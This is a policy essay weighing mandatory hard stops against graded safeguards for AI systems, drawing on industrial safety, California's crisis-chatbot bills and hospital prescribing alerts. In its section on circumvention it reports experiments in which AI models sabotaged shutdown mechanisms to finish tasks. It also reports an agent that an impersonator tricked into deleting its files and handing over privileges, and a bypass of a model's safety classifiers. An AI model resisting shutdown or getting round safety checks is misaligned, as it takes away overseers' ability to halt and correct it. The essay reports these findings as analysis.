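# Mandatory hard stops or voluntary graded safeguards for AI systems

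## What hard stops and graded safeguards are, and how each can fail

A hard stop halts a system, or blocks one of its actions, when a set condition holds, and the user cannot dismiss it. The automatic shutdown of a refinery is one example. Graded safeguards are measures of rising severity that an operator matches to the risk, the user or the setting, starting with a notice, then a limit or a restricted mode, and perhaps finally a suspension. Both approaches are old. In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Oren Perez (2026) traces legal duties to make machinery stoppable back to the nineteenth century. In 1893, the United States Congress required interstate railways to fit continuous brakes.

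AI has revived the question because AI systems increasingly act instead of only answering. An agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or a brokerage account, can sell shares or delete files before anyone has read its output. The stakes are higher still with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which laws usually define by training compute or cost. A regulator can require a mechanism that forcibly halts such systems in defined conditions, as the European Union's AI Act begins to do with its clause on a stop button for high-risk systems. Alternatively, the regulator can leave developers and operators free to choose their own warnings, limits and other graded measures.

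### Two questions that often merge

The choice between mandatory hard stops and voluntary graded safeguards combines two questions. The first is whether the law requires a measure or the firm chooses to adopt it. The second is whether the system halts when danger appears or responds by degrees. Either answer to the first question can go with either answer to the second, and all four combinations exist.

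| | Hard stop | Graded safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **Required** | The European ban on running a hazardous plant whose safety measures are seriously deficient | California's rule that any refinery employee may recommend a shutdown and the operator in charge may order one |
| **Voluntary** | A bank that sets its own software to refuse any transfer above a fixed sum | The filters on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, which pass risky requests to a weaker model |

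Whether safeguards should be mandatory is a separate question from whether they should be hard stops or graded. If firms neglect safety under commercial pressure, that is a reason to make safeguards mandatory, but they could still be graded. If sudden halts injure people, that is a reason against both mandatory and voluntary hard stops.

Users can dismiss a graded safeguard but not a hard stop. A soft stop, which is a warning or block that the user can dismiss, is therefore a graded safeguard, however alarming it looks. A series of graded measures can also include a hard stop as its highest step. In chemical plants, an alarm calls the operator, and an automatic shutdown follows if a measured condition crosses a threshold, with relief valves and physical containment as backup. The main question in such a plant is which conditions should trigger the shutdown directly.

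A shutdown capability is the maintained technical means to halt a system, whether or not anyone has a duty to use it. A stop order is a binding instruction from a public authority to halt or restrict a system. Perez repeatedly faults existing AI statutes for requiring a shutdown capability without specifying who may issue a stop order and on what evidence.

### The parts of a stop

Some industrial robots stop when something breaks a light curtain, a row of beams across the opening of their work area. The broken beam is the trigger, the defined condition that sets off the stop. The curtain is the detector, and the action is the command that brings the arm to rest. The safe state, in which a halted system does no further harm, is a standstill that the controller keeps monitoring. An override is a permitted way for an authorised person to continue despite the stop, such as a setup mode in which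 a fitter moves the arm slowly with the curtain off. On Universal Robots arms, the restart after this kind of stop can be automatic or require somebody to reset the system by hand.

Many machines also have an interlock, a device that prevents operation unless a safety condition holds. For example, an interlock can keep a press from running while its guard is open. The detector in any of these devices can halt the machine when there is no danger (a false stop) or fail to halt it when there is (a missed stop).

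How a system stops needs as much thought as what triggers the stop. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three types of stop. Category 0 cuts power at once. Category 1 brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts power. Category 2 leaves the power on after the machine stops. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, a category 0 stop makes every joint of a robot arm brake as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its programmed path, whereas a category 1 stop keeps it on the path. An ordinary "glide stop" on a Washington metro escalator slows the steps gently over as much as 60 inches, but an emergency stop takes effect immediately and can make riders fall.

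Abruptly halting a chemical plant can cause the release that the operators wanted to prevent, because the running process keeps heat and pressure under control. American law therefore requires qualified operators to carry out emergency shutdowns in a safe and orderly sequence. Similarly, Perez points out that an AI agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and sent instructions, and a clean stop has to close each of them in turn. If someone halts an agent halfway through moving a company's files, the files may not be in a safe state.

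### How often a stop works when someone needs it

Most safety devices sit idle for months, so the important measure is the chance that a device fails when it is needed. Engineers call this the average probability of failure on demand. For a single device with a simple failure pattern, this depends on λ, the rate of dangerous failures (those that leave the device unable to act), and T, the interval between full tests. The device works right after a test. The chance that it has since failed unnoticed grows roughly as λt, where t is the time since the test, until the next test reveals the fault and someone repairs it. The average over the interval is λT/2.

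With λ = 0.01 a year, or one dangerous failure per hundred device-years, yearly tests give a failure probability of 0.005, so the stop would fail about once in 200 demands. Monthly tests lower this to about 0.0004, or once in 2,400 demands, without any change to the device, because its owner discovers failures sooner.

The formula holds only under conditions set out in *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Demands must be rare, at most one a year and at most twice the test frequency. Repairs must be quick, and the resulting probability must be small. For a chain of components, the failure probability is the sum of the figures for the sensor, the logic and the final element. HSE's example is a hypothetical valve with 0.016 dangerous failures a year and a full test every four years, which gives a failure probability of 0.032. Quarterly partial tests,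 which catch a stuck valve or a faulty solenoid but not a valve that closes incompletely, more than halve this to 0.015. Hourly partial tests would still leave 0.014, because most of what remains comes from faults the partial tests miss. This matters to a regulator who asks an AI developer to test its shutdown. If the drill confirms only that the command goes out, and not that running copies have ended and credentials have lapsed, frequent drills will improve the headline figure but leave most of the risk unchanged.

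Periodic testing helps with relays because they wear out. A software fault is a design error that is present from the first day, so the chapter *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* treats each run of a safety program as an independent trial with a constant probability of failure. Apart from hang-ups that a reset cures, testing the same program again repairs nothing, and the formula λT/2 does not describe the risk.

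The chapter deals with software in general. A learned detector, such as a classifier trained on examples to recognise requests that look dangerous, differs even more from the relay. Its errors are systematic, so a phrasing that gets past it once will tend to do so again. People can also search for those phrasings, so the dangerous requests it meets are not a random sample and can't be treated as independent trials. A classifier that catches 99% of dangerous requests in a test may catch almost none from somebody who has found the phrasings it misses. An example came within days of Claude Fable 5's public release on 9 June 2026. Its classifiers diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, but the US government pointed to a demonstrated way round them. Anthropic called the bypass narrow and already known, and later trained a classifier that blocked it. A failure rate measured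 in testing can't show how many other bypasses remained.

Attackers can target conventional safety software too. In 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. Its makers had built it to reprogram the controllers that were meant to bring the plant to a safe state.

### Stops that people do not use, and stops that they defeat

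A reliable emergency stop works only if someone presses it. On 27 February 2026, at about five in the morning, Steven McCluskey fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his clothing caught in the mechanism. Over the next 22 minutes more than a dozen people walked past him, according to Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026), which draws on reporting by NBC Boston and the Boston Globe. Two briefly tried to help. Nobody pressed the emergency stop until a transit employee halted the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later. The hazard was visible, the button was marked, and anyone was allowed to press it.

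The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, someone used the stop within about two minutes, according to Perez. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) adds that the rider just ahead pressed it and that the victim suffered only a hand injury. Two accidents are too few to show that the campaign made the difference, particularly since the second victim had another rider within reach. Publicizing the buttons also risks misuse. Washington's transit authority at first didn't advertise its escalator buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and riders would fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled the rider.

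Airline pilots, unlike passers-by, are trained, but their record is also poor. Airline policies require pilots to break off a landing and climb away to try again, a manoeuvre called a go-around, when the approach is unstable, for example when the aircraft comes in too fast. About 4% of approaches are unstable, and only around 3% of those end in a go-around, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017). This means that about forty in a thousand approaches should end in a go-around for this reason, but roughly one does.

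The policy requires the pilot to go around, and the aircraft can do so, but nothing forces the pilot to comply. This is a required stop without an interlock. The figure gives reason to doubt that a written duty will produce the decision, but it is weaker evidence that a machine should take over. Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* ranks failure to go around as the leading risk factor in approach and landing accidents, but also cautions that the go-around has its own risks, which the industry should understand before it encourages more of them.

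People often defeat devices that compel them. Circumvention means getting round a safeguard in a way its designer did not permit, and German factories provide unusually good figures on it. Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery*, surveyed about a thousand workplace-safety experts and examined about 200 machines in detail. According to DGUV, the German Social Accident Insurance, the experts estimated that safeguards were permanently or temporarily defeated on at least 37% of stationary industrial machines. Most of the tampered machines were recent models that carried the European conformity mark, so old equipment does not explain the result. Later accounts differ on whether the 37% estimate refers to machines or to individual guards.

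A follow-up survey of 839 people between 2020 and 2022, DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, put the share of machines with defeated safeguards at 27.2%, and at 39.6% in wood and metal firms. Its respondents came through trade fairs, journals and social media, so they may not represent German industry as a whole, and their answers are most useful for showing why people defeat safeguards. They did so mainly while clearing faults, setting up or repairing a machine, when they needed to see it move and the guard prevented that. About 45% of respondents said that colleagues frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, the type that often has an interlock. Only 15% said so of light barriers and similar devices, which get in the way less. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) likewise traces much of the tampering to machines that lack a safe mode for setup and troubleshooting.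 In the terms used above, workers improvised an override that the design lacked.

Half of the respondents recalled a case in which a superior knew about the tampering. Firms that tolerated tampering reported defeated safeguards on 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% at other firms. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) gives an estimate of about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany from defeated safeguards.

An AI system may itself circumvent a hard stop. Perez reviews experiments in which Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, most of them from 2025. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. These were contrived dilemmas, and in a benchmark of ordinary, benign scenarios, models resisted shutdown about 16% of the time. In a case of the opposite fault, an agent shut itself down,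 deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

The remedy for both faults is to put the stop outside the model. A model's output becomes an action only when a conventional program executes it, so whoever controls that program can revoke a credential or cut a connection regardless of what the model writes. The stop also needs authentication, or an impersonator can trigger it.

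### Weighing a halt against a graded response

These failures can go into one comparison. It is ordinary expected-value reasoning and not a formula from a safety standard. A hard stop beats a graded measure when

p · s · (1 − b) · (H − S) > (1 − p) · f · C

The left side is the gain in dangerous situations, where p is the share of all situations that are dangerous, s is the share of those that the detector catches, and b is the share of caught cases in which people or systems bypass the stop. H is the harm that the stop averts beyond what the graded measure would have averted, and S is the harm that the stopping itself does. The right side is the loss in safe situations, where 1 − p is their share of all situations, f is the rate of false stops among them, and C is the loss from each false stop.

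In an invented example, one situation in a hundred is dangerous, the detector catches 90% of those, circumvention defeats a quarter of the stops, and 2% of safe situations trigger a false stop. The hard stop is then worthwhile if H − S is more than about three times C. If danger is ten times rarer and nothing else changes, H − S must be more than about thirty times C, and the detector produces about 22 false stops for every true one. For rare dangers, the false-stop rate can matter more than the detection rate. If S exceeds H, as it can when someone abruptly shuts down a chemical plant, no detector is good enough to justify the stop.

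A higher f can also raise b, because workers defeat guards that interrupt their work. In the formula, circumvention reduces only the benefit. This suits a chatbot filter that ill-intentioned users work hard to evade while everyone else puts up with it. It suits a permanently defeated machine guard less well, because that guard produces no false stops either. In that case the factor 1 − b belongs on both sides and cancels, so tampering reduces the value of the stop without changing which measure is better.

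The case for a mandatory hard stop is that people left to decide for themselves may be slow, hesitant or paid to keep going. Trained pilots with a written duty to break off certain approaches did so about 3% of the time. An agent can liquidate a portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations, and graded warnings don't help at that speed. The party that profits from a running system may have little wish to interrupt it, and a firm that halts alone can lose customers to one that does not, whereas a legal duty binds both. Current practice leaves the matter open and produces few stops. Perez found none in roughly 80% of 1,213 incidents of AI harm. When the harm is grave and irreversible, H is large enough to justify even many false stops. An inspector can also test a fixed trigger before an accident.

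The case for voluntary graded safeguards starts with detector errors. A learned detector will trigger wrongly in ways that nobody can list in advance, and forcing a halt on every trigger makes each mistake more damaging. A mistaken warning or restricted mode does less harm, so an operator can trigger it earlier and on weaker evidence. This matters for agents that drift out of bounds through small, individually sensible steps, none of which would justify a halt. In one study that Perez cites, a simple monitor flagged most violations three to four steps before they happened. Developers can also retune a threshold within days of finding a bypass, much faster than a statute can be changed. Another practical argument comes from German industry, where workers mostly left light barriers alone but bypassed the guards that stopped them from doing their jobs.

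## Chatbots and users in crisis: a forced pause or graded responses

In 2026 California legislators considered a hard stop for chatbot conversations. Assembly Bill 1988, the Preventing AI User Self Endangerment (PAUSE) Act, would have stopped a chatbot from replying to a user who had twice within 72 hours expressed an intent or desire to harm themselves or somebody else. The chatbot could not have resumed until someone working for the company had reviewed the case. The bill passed the Assembly but had died in the Senate by late July. In September the state enacted a different law, for users under 18, which lets a chatbot keep replying during a crisis but requires its operator to involve a parent or a helpline.

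Both measures concern companion chatbots, which California law defines as AI systems that respond in a humanlike way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many interactions. Replika, Character.AI and Nomi sell such chatbots as friends or partners. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026), the staff analysis for the bill's first hearing, also counts general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini, because they can remember earlier chats and use emotional language. About half of teenagers report using companion chatbots, and 11% use them daily, according to figures from Minnesota's attorney general cited in the analysis.

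Legislators worried mainly about chatbots that agree too readily. A despairing person may need somebody to disagree with them. The analysis cites Cheng and colleagues, who reported in *Science* in 2026 that AI systems validated deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than human respondents did. It also cites Dohnány and colleagues (2025), who describe a loop in which a vulnerable user's beliefs shape the chatbot's replies, which then strengthen those beliefs.

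The committee's staff listed eighteen cases from 2023 to 2026 in which a chatbot allegedly contributed to self-harm, suicide or violence. One is the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, in April 2025. ChatGPT allegedly validated his suicidal thoughts over several months and discouraged him from turning to his family, who sued OpenAI for wrongful death. The list shows the kind of failure the bill's supporters had in mind, but it comes largely from lawsuits and press reports and can't show how often chatbots cause such harm. The psychiatrists the analysis cites on delusions also stop short of claiming that chatbots cause psychosis.

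### What the PAUSE Act required

The trigger was a "credible crisis expression", a statement that reasonably indicates an intent or desire to harm oneself or others. Operators would have had to judge this from context and not from keywords alone, so a user who mentioned suicide while discussing a novel should not have set it off. Every operator offering a companion chatbot in California would have had to run a system to detect such statements.

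When the system detected one, the chatbot had to warn the user that another within 72 hours would suspend the conversation. The warning also had to acknowledge the user's distress without judgement, encourage them to seek human support at once, and prominently display the contact details of 988, the American suicide and crisis lifeline. This was a soft stop because the user could carry on after reading the warning.

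If the system detected another such statement within the 72 hours, a "crisis interruption pause" had to begin immediately. The chatbot had to stop conversing, show the 988 details again, and explain that the pause was meant to interrupt rumination (circling over the same painful thoughts) and would last until a human moderator had reviewed the chat. The operator could not call the pause a punishment or tell users how great a risk it thought they posed. Users could not dismiss the pause, so the bill's short series of graded measures ended in a hard stop.

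In the bill's first version, from February, the chatbot itself had to detect that a user was repeating or escalating a crisis statement, and then pause for 20 minutes. GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026) reproduces the bill with the passages that the amendment of 14 April struck out. The amendment made the operator responsible for detection through a monitoring system, which could be separate from the model. That is an improvement, since a model that has spent hours agreeing with a user may be bad at detecting when to stop.

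The amendment also replaced the timer with a human moderator. A 20-minute pause needs no staff, and the user knows when it will end, but the same conversation then resumes without anyone having looked at it. A moderator has to look at the conversation before it resumes, so the user waits for as long as the company takes.

### What the moderator had to do

The moderator could be any employee or agent of the operator. They had to read the statement in context, choose a course of action under the operator's published policy, and record their reasons. The policy had to cover ending the pause, suspending or cancelling the account, and notifying "appropriate contacts or authorities". The bill required the pause and the review but left the choice of response to the company.

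The California Board of Behavioral Sciences, which licenses therapists and counsellors, supported the bill but saw gaps in this arrangement. Its *Bill Analysis* (2026) reports that staff asked Pellerin's office whether moderators should have minimum training, such as in responding to suicidal crises, and whether the review should have a time limit. They also asked what evidence supported the choice of 72 hours.

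The missing time limit is the most serious of these gaps. If a user had triggered the pause at three in the morning and the moderators started work at nine, the chatbot could lawfully have stayed silent for six hours. A company could have met its duty with a small daytime team. A legal deadline of, for example, fifteen minutes would have required night shifts and made the rule much more expensive.

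The 72-hour window would also have had odd effects. Someone who said every four days for months that they intended to die would have received a warning each time but never a pause, while a user who answered the warning with "I mean it" could have been cut off within seconds. Because the bill counted statements without grading them, a first message describing an immediate plan would have brought only a warning. Operators could have chosen to do more, but the required stop would not have applied.

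Operators would have had to record every crisis expression they detected, the length and conditions of every pause, and what they did in response. From 2028, they would have had to report this information each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. An injured user could have sued for an injunction and for damages of at least $1,000 per violation.

### Support, opposition and the end of the bill

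Katrina Baker, a crisis counsellor, told the committee that she had drafted the bill, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). She works in technology and has volunteered for five years on the 988 line with Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services, which sponsored the bill. Her father died by suicide. She said that about one in eight adolescents and young adults ask chatbots for mental health advice, including about one in five of those aged 18 to 21. She also said that companies already had the necessary tools, such as contextual detection and session controls. Family doctors, children's services and addiction programmes also supported the bill.

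Pellerin argued that companies' own safeguards had proved easy to get around, so legislators should impose a legal duty rather than expect the industry to regulate itself. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said she had "really struggled" with the bill because California lets only licensed professionals provide mental health care, and chatbots should not be having these conversations at all. She still supported the pause as a first step towards products that are safe by design.

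Nobody at the hearing raised the opposite concern, that a chatbot's silence might hurt the person it was meant to protect. The only registered opponent, the cable industry's California Broadband & Video Association, objected to the definition of a companion chatbot. It wanted the narrower definition in a 2025 New York law, which covers software designed, marketed or optimised to simulate a sustained relationship. Under that definition, the software must also remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotions, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters.

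This would have changed the bill a good deal. Of the eighteen cases on the committee's list, thirteen involve ChatGPT or Gemini and five involve products sold mainly for companionship. A company could have argued that a general-purpose assistant is not designed to simulate a relationship, and much of the conduct that prompted the bill might have fallen outside it.

Three Assembly committees approved the bill 14–0, 16–0 and 15–0, according to the floor analysis (California Assembly, *AB 1988*, 2026). Fiscal staff expected negligible costs for the state's health department and unknown, possibly significant costs for the courts. Their estimate excluded the moderators' wages, which the companies would have paid. In June the Senate's privacy committee scheduled three hearings, and Pellerin had each one cancelled. The bill had died in that committee by 23 July, according to Helms's *Legislative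 Update* (2026) to the licensing board, though no committee had voted against it.

### How many paused users would be in danger

Few users of a large chatbot service are in a suicidal crisis at any one time, so most of the flags raised by even a good detector will be false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that over three days 0.15% of users, or 1,500 in every million, express a real intent to harm themselves, and that the detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

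The detector then flags 1,350 users who are in danger and 9,985 who are not. Only about 12% of the flagged users are true cases:

1,350 / (1,350 + 9,985) ≈ 0.12

If the chatbot stopped responding at the first flag, it would cut off about seven people without cause for every one in danger. Those seven might be writing a grim story, worrying about a friend or venting about a boss. Under the PAUSE Act, they would receive only a warning with a helpline number, which would inconvenience them little.

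How much requiring a repeated statement improves on this depends on why the detector makes mistakes. Assume that every flagged user writes something similar again within the 72 hours. If the errors are random, the detector catches 90% of the flagged users in danger the second time and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would then pause 1,215 users in danger and about 100 others, so about 92% of pauses would be correct. But a learned detector tends to repeat its mistakes. If a novelist's dialogue triggers it once, the next page probably will too. If half of the wrongly flagged users trigger it again, it would pause about 5,000 of them, and only about 20% of pauses would be correct.

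| Per million users, in three days | In danger | Not in danger | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged once (warning) | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Flagged twice, random errors (pause) | 1,215 | 100 | 92% |
| Flagged twice, half of the errors repeat (pause) | 1,215 | 4,993 | 20% |

The errors also lengthen the wait for review. At ten minutes per review, the repeated errors would require more than 1,000 hours of reading every three days for each million users, compared with about 220 hours if errors were random. Users in danger would wait in the same queue as the novelists. Each mistaken pause would also expose a private conversation to a stranger, which a warning would not do.

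The share of users in danger matters just as much. If 1% of a service's users were in crisis instead of 0.15%, nearly half of the people the same detector flagged once would actually be in crisis. A companion app that appeals to lonely people may be closer to 1% than an assistant used for homework and recipes. This difference supports the cable association's narrow definition better than the association's own argument does. But most of the alleged deaths on the committee's list involve general-purpose assistants, where a pause would be wrong more often.

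### What silence does to a person in distress

Even when a chatbot is right to pause a conversation, the pause still has to help the user. The bill's findings state that suicidal moments often involve acute distress and narrowed thinking rather than a fixed intent, and that time-based pauses can reduce emotional intensity and impulsivity. They attribute this to crisis counselling research but name no study. In its letter of support, Didi Hirsch made the related claim that timely human intervention can significantly reduce the risk of harm, often within minutes.

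The letter's claim is about human contact, which a chatbot does not provide by going silent. The pause displays a phone number, but the user has to call it. Users who call reach someone trained for the situation, and according to the bill's findings, most such contacts are brief and aim to calm the person and connect them with support. Users who don't call are left alone with a chatbot that has stopped responding. The benefit of the pause therefore depends on how many users would call and how many would not, and the bill's findings include no estimate of either.

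The second group could be large. Fraser and colleagues (2026), quoted in the committee's analysis, write that users value companion chatbots for their constant availability and freedom from judgement, and that the chatbots may support people through stress, loss or limited access to human help. Someone who chose a chatbot because they could not face a person may not call a stranger when the chatbot pauses, and may also take the pause as a rejection. The bill's wording rules, which banned describing the pause as a punishment, would have softened that feeling but could not have removed it.

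The graded alternative is to keep the chatbot talking under tighter limits. It could refuse to give dangerous information, repeat the referral and encourage the user to contact somebody they trust. But this relies on the chatbot when its supporters and critics trust it least. Didi Hirsch cited a 2025 Stanford study in which chatbots gave inappropriate and harmful responses to users with serious mental health conditions, including suicidal thoughts. It also cited Brown University research in which chatbots failed to meet standards of clinical care even when researchers prompted them to use established therapy techniques.

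These studies are evidence against leaving an ordinary chatbot to handle a crisis, though newer models may do better. They don't compare a flawed reply with no reply. A chatbot that encourages a suicidal user is plainly worse than silence, but one that reliably stays calm and keeps directing them to help may well be better, particularly if the moderator takes hours to respond. In that case the pause would do more harm than it prevented, and under the earlier comparison formula it couldn't be justified however accurate the detector was.

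Operators could settle much of this with a trial that randomly assigns flagged users to either a short pause or a restricted conversation, gives both groups the same helpline details, and compares how many contact a counsellor. The trial would need ethical review and a way to protect anyone in immediate danger. Without such evidence, a short pause with a guaranteed human response has a stronger case than an indefinite pause, because it depends less on what the user does alone.

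### Getting round the pause

The warning in the PAUSE Act specified exactly what would end the conversation. This was fair to users, but anyone who wanted to keep talking could also learn from it what to avoid. They could hint at their intentions, attribute them to a friend or present them as fiction. A detector that takes context into account may catch some of these messages, but a more sensitive detector will also pause more conversations with people who really are writing fiction.

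Concealment does more damage here than with a machine guard. A factory worker who ties back a guard still knows that the press is dangerous. A user who hides distress to avoid a pause loses the referral as well as the pause, and the operator no longer knows that anything is wrong. If enough users do this, the hard stop also weakens the graded measures.

Users can also open another account or switch to another service. The PAUSE Act would have applied to every operator in California, so users could not have avoided its requirements by finding a company with laxer rules. But it did not require operators to recognise returning users or tell other operators about a pause, and the count of crisis statements could restart elsewhere.

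A shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026 shows that a hard stop such as an account ban may achieve little alone. According to the committee's analysis, OpenAI had banned the attacker's account eight months earlier, after its systems flagged posts about gun violence, but had not alerted Canadian police. After the attack, in which eight people died, the company discovered that the attacker had opened another account.

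The PAUSE Act might not have changed this outcome. It would have required a moderator to review the case and record a decision, and the operator's policy would have had to cover notifying the authorities, but the moderator could still have chosen only to cancel the account. A duty to report the most serious threats to the authorities would address the failure more directly, although false alarms would lead police to visit innocent people.

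### What companies do by choice, and what California now requires

The committee's analysis quotes OpenAI's moderation policy, which describes a graded system with a hard stop as its last step. Classifiers and other automated tools look for content that may break the company's rules, which forbid using its services for suicide, self-harm or violence. Staff may review what the tools find. The company can then warn the user, limit their access or close the account, taking into account the severity of the violation and any earlier ones.

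This policy uses "may" for almost every step, so OpenAI can fit its response to the case, but a user can't count on any particular response. The policy also puts a statement about suicide under the same heading as a breach of the terms of use, a framing the PAUSE Act would have forbidden during a pause.

Other companies have chosen to do less. The analysis describes a podcast host who told Nomi AI in early 2025 that its chatbot had urged him to kill himself. A representative replied that the company did not want to "censor" the chatbot. If one company shows helpline notices and another regards them as censorship, the users most at risk may move to the second. This is a good reason for a legal minimum, whether or not it includes a stop.

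California's Senate Bill 243, enacted in 2025, covers users of all ages. It prohibits operators from letting a companion chatbot engage with users unless they maintain a protocol to prevent it from producing suicidal or self-harm content. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The law therefore blocks the whole service if the operator has no protocol, but within a conversation it requires only a notice that the user can ignore.

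Senate Bill 1119, or Adam's Law, adds duties towards users under 18. The governor signed it on 10 September 2026, and its main safeguards apply from July 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator that determines there is a credible and imminent threat that a child will engage in suicide or self-harm must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a direct connection to a crisis helpline, or do both. The notice option does not apply if the notice itself would risk serious harm to the child, and neither measure requires the chatbot to stop.

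| | SB 243 (2025) | SB 1119 (2026) | AB 1988 (not enacted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Users** | All ages | Under 18 | All ages |
| **Trigger** | User expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm | Two statements within 72 hours of intent or desire to harm oneself or others |
| **Required response** | Referral to a crisis service | Notice to a parent or direct access to a helpline | Silence, with helpline details on screen |
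| **Can the chat continue?** | Yes | Yes, within time limits | Only after a moderator's review |

A fixed rule handles the exception for parents who might themselves be a danger badly. If a child confides that a parent is violent, the chatbot should not automatically message that parent. The law leaves the operator to judge whether a parent might be a danger, and allows the helpline as another way to comply.

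Adam's Law does contain hard stops, but they take effect when a time limit runs out. By default, a child can use a companion chatbot for at most one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent with a linked account can change these limits. Because the limits don't depend on what the child writes, a poem mistaken for a threat can't trigger them, and an auditor can check them easily. But they can also cut off a child who is describing a crisis, and the clause on time limits makes no exception for this. An operator could reduce the risk by putting the helpline connection on the screen that appears when time is up.

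The limits may also help when a crisis detector misses a problem, because a cap on session length interrupts a long conversation without anyone having to recognise the danger. Several of the alleged cases on the committee's list developed over hours or months rather than in one alarming message. For users aged 16 and 17, the law allows a chatbot to carry memories between conversations by default only if the operator guards against the "degradation" of its safety measures, and it lists limits on long exchanges as one possible way to do so. However, the daily limit covers only chatbots under one operator's control, so a child who reaches it can switch to another operator's chatbot.

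Adam's Law depends on identifying which users are children. Operators can use age information from the user's operating system or app store, or they can apply most of the protections to everyone. Misclassified adults get an unwanted time limit, and misclassified children lose the protections altogether. Even when users are classified correctly, the law doesn't cover adults, although only four of the eleven self-harm cases on the committee's list involve a user under 18. For adults in California, the required response to a crisis is still the referral under SB 243.

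This preference for duties short of a halt is common. Perez finds that American state laws on AI require reporting, assessment or disclosure but give no authority the power to interrupt a running system. Only seven of the forty AI governance instruments he surveyed in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam contain binding requirements to stop.

From July 2027, California will require operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they issued and what protocols they follow. The number of referrals does not measure how many were mistaken or whether anyone called the helpline. The PAUSE Act's records of each pause, its length and the action that followed would have been better evidence of whether stopping the conversation helped.

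## Hospital prescribing software: warnings that can and cannot be dismissed

Most of the software that checks doctors' prescriptions applies fixed rules written by people, such as a list of drugs that are dangerous together, and is not learned AI. It is useful here because researchers have compared stops of different strengths in working hospitals, in one case by randomly assigning nearly two thousand clinicians.

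When a doctor enters an order, the program compares it with the patient's record, including other drugs, allergies and test results. If the order breaks a rule, an alert appears. Alerts appear for 6% to 8% of orders, according to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, a summary of a review by Yale researchers.

The mildest alerts are passive and display information without requiring a response. A doctor can close a soft stop by entering a reason, while a hard stop may require them to phone the pharmacy. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, a Yale review by Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018), counts an alert as a hard stop even if a third party can override it, as long as the doctor cannot.

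### Why doctors dismiss most warnings

Clinicians immediately dismiss up to 95% of alerts, according to Powers and colleagues. *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* reports that clinicians overrode 98% of 850,672 medication alerts in 2023. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* reports 101,492 drug allergy alerts in the same year, about eleven per affected patient, and clinicians overrode 98.9% of them.

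The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which people who see too many irrelevant warnings start to dismiss all of them by habit. The allergy figures fit this explanation, since clinicians overrode 98.5% of the alerts about life-threatening reactions, nearly the same as the 98.9% for milder ones.

But a high override rate does not prove that the doctors were wrong. Many of the allergy alerts concerned itching, a rash or nausea, and a patient may since have taken the drug without trouble. The review *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* found that prescribers considered most of their overrides of allergy alerts appropriate, although they were judging their own decisions. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review, found that the share of appropriate overrides varied widely by alert type. It had too little data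 to estimate how often inappropriate overrides harmed patients.

Clinicians respond when an alert gives them new information. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examines warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them break these drugs down slowly. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63%. They accepted only 40% when the patient had already taken such a painkiller, and the study's figures imply that they accepted about 96% of the other alerts.

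Some alerts have little to do with safety. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* reports a survey in which hospital doctors ranked alerts by how troublesome they were. The top-ranked alert was a notice that pharmacists would not check prescriptions after a certain time, followed by a notice that the hospital would be paid less for prescriptions of more than seven drugs. The hospital responded by removing two types of alert that it considered unimportant for safety. Removing such alerts is the easiest remedy for alert fatigue, and a hospital can try it before making any warning harder to dismiss.

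### The warfarin trial

Taking warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, often sold as Bactrim, makes dangerous bleeding much more likely. Brian Strom, an epidemiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, called the interaction "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter". The combination therefore looked like a good candidate for a hard stop.

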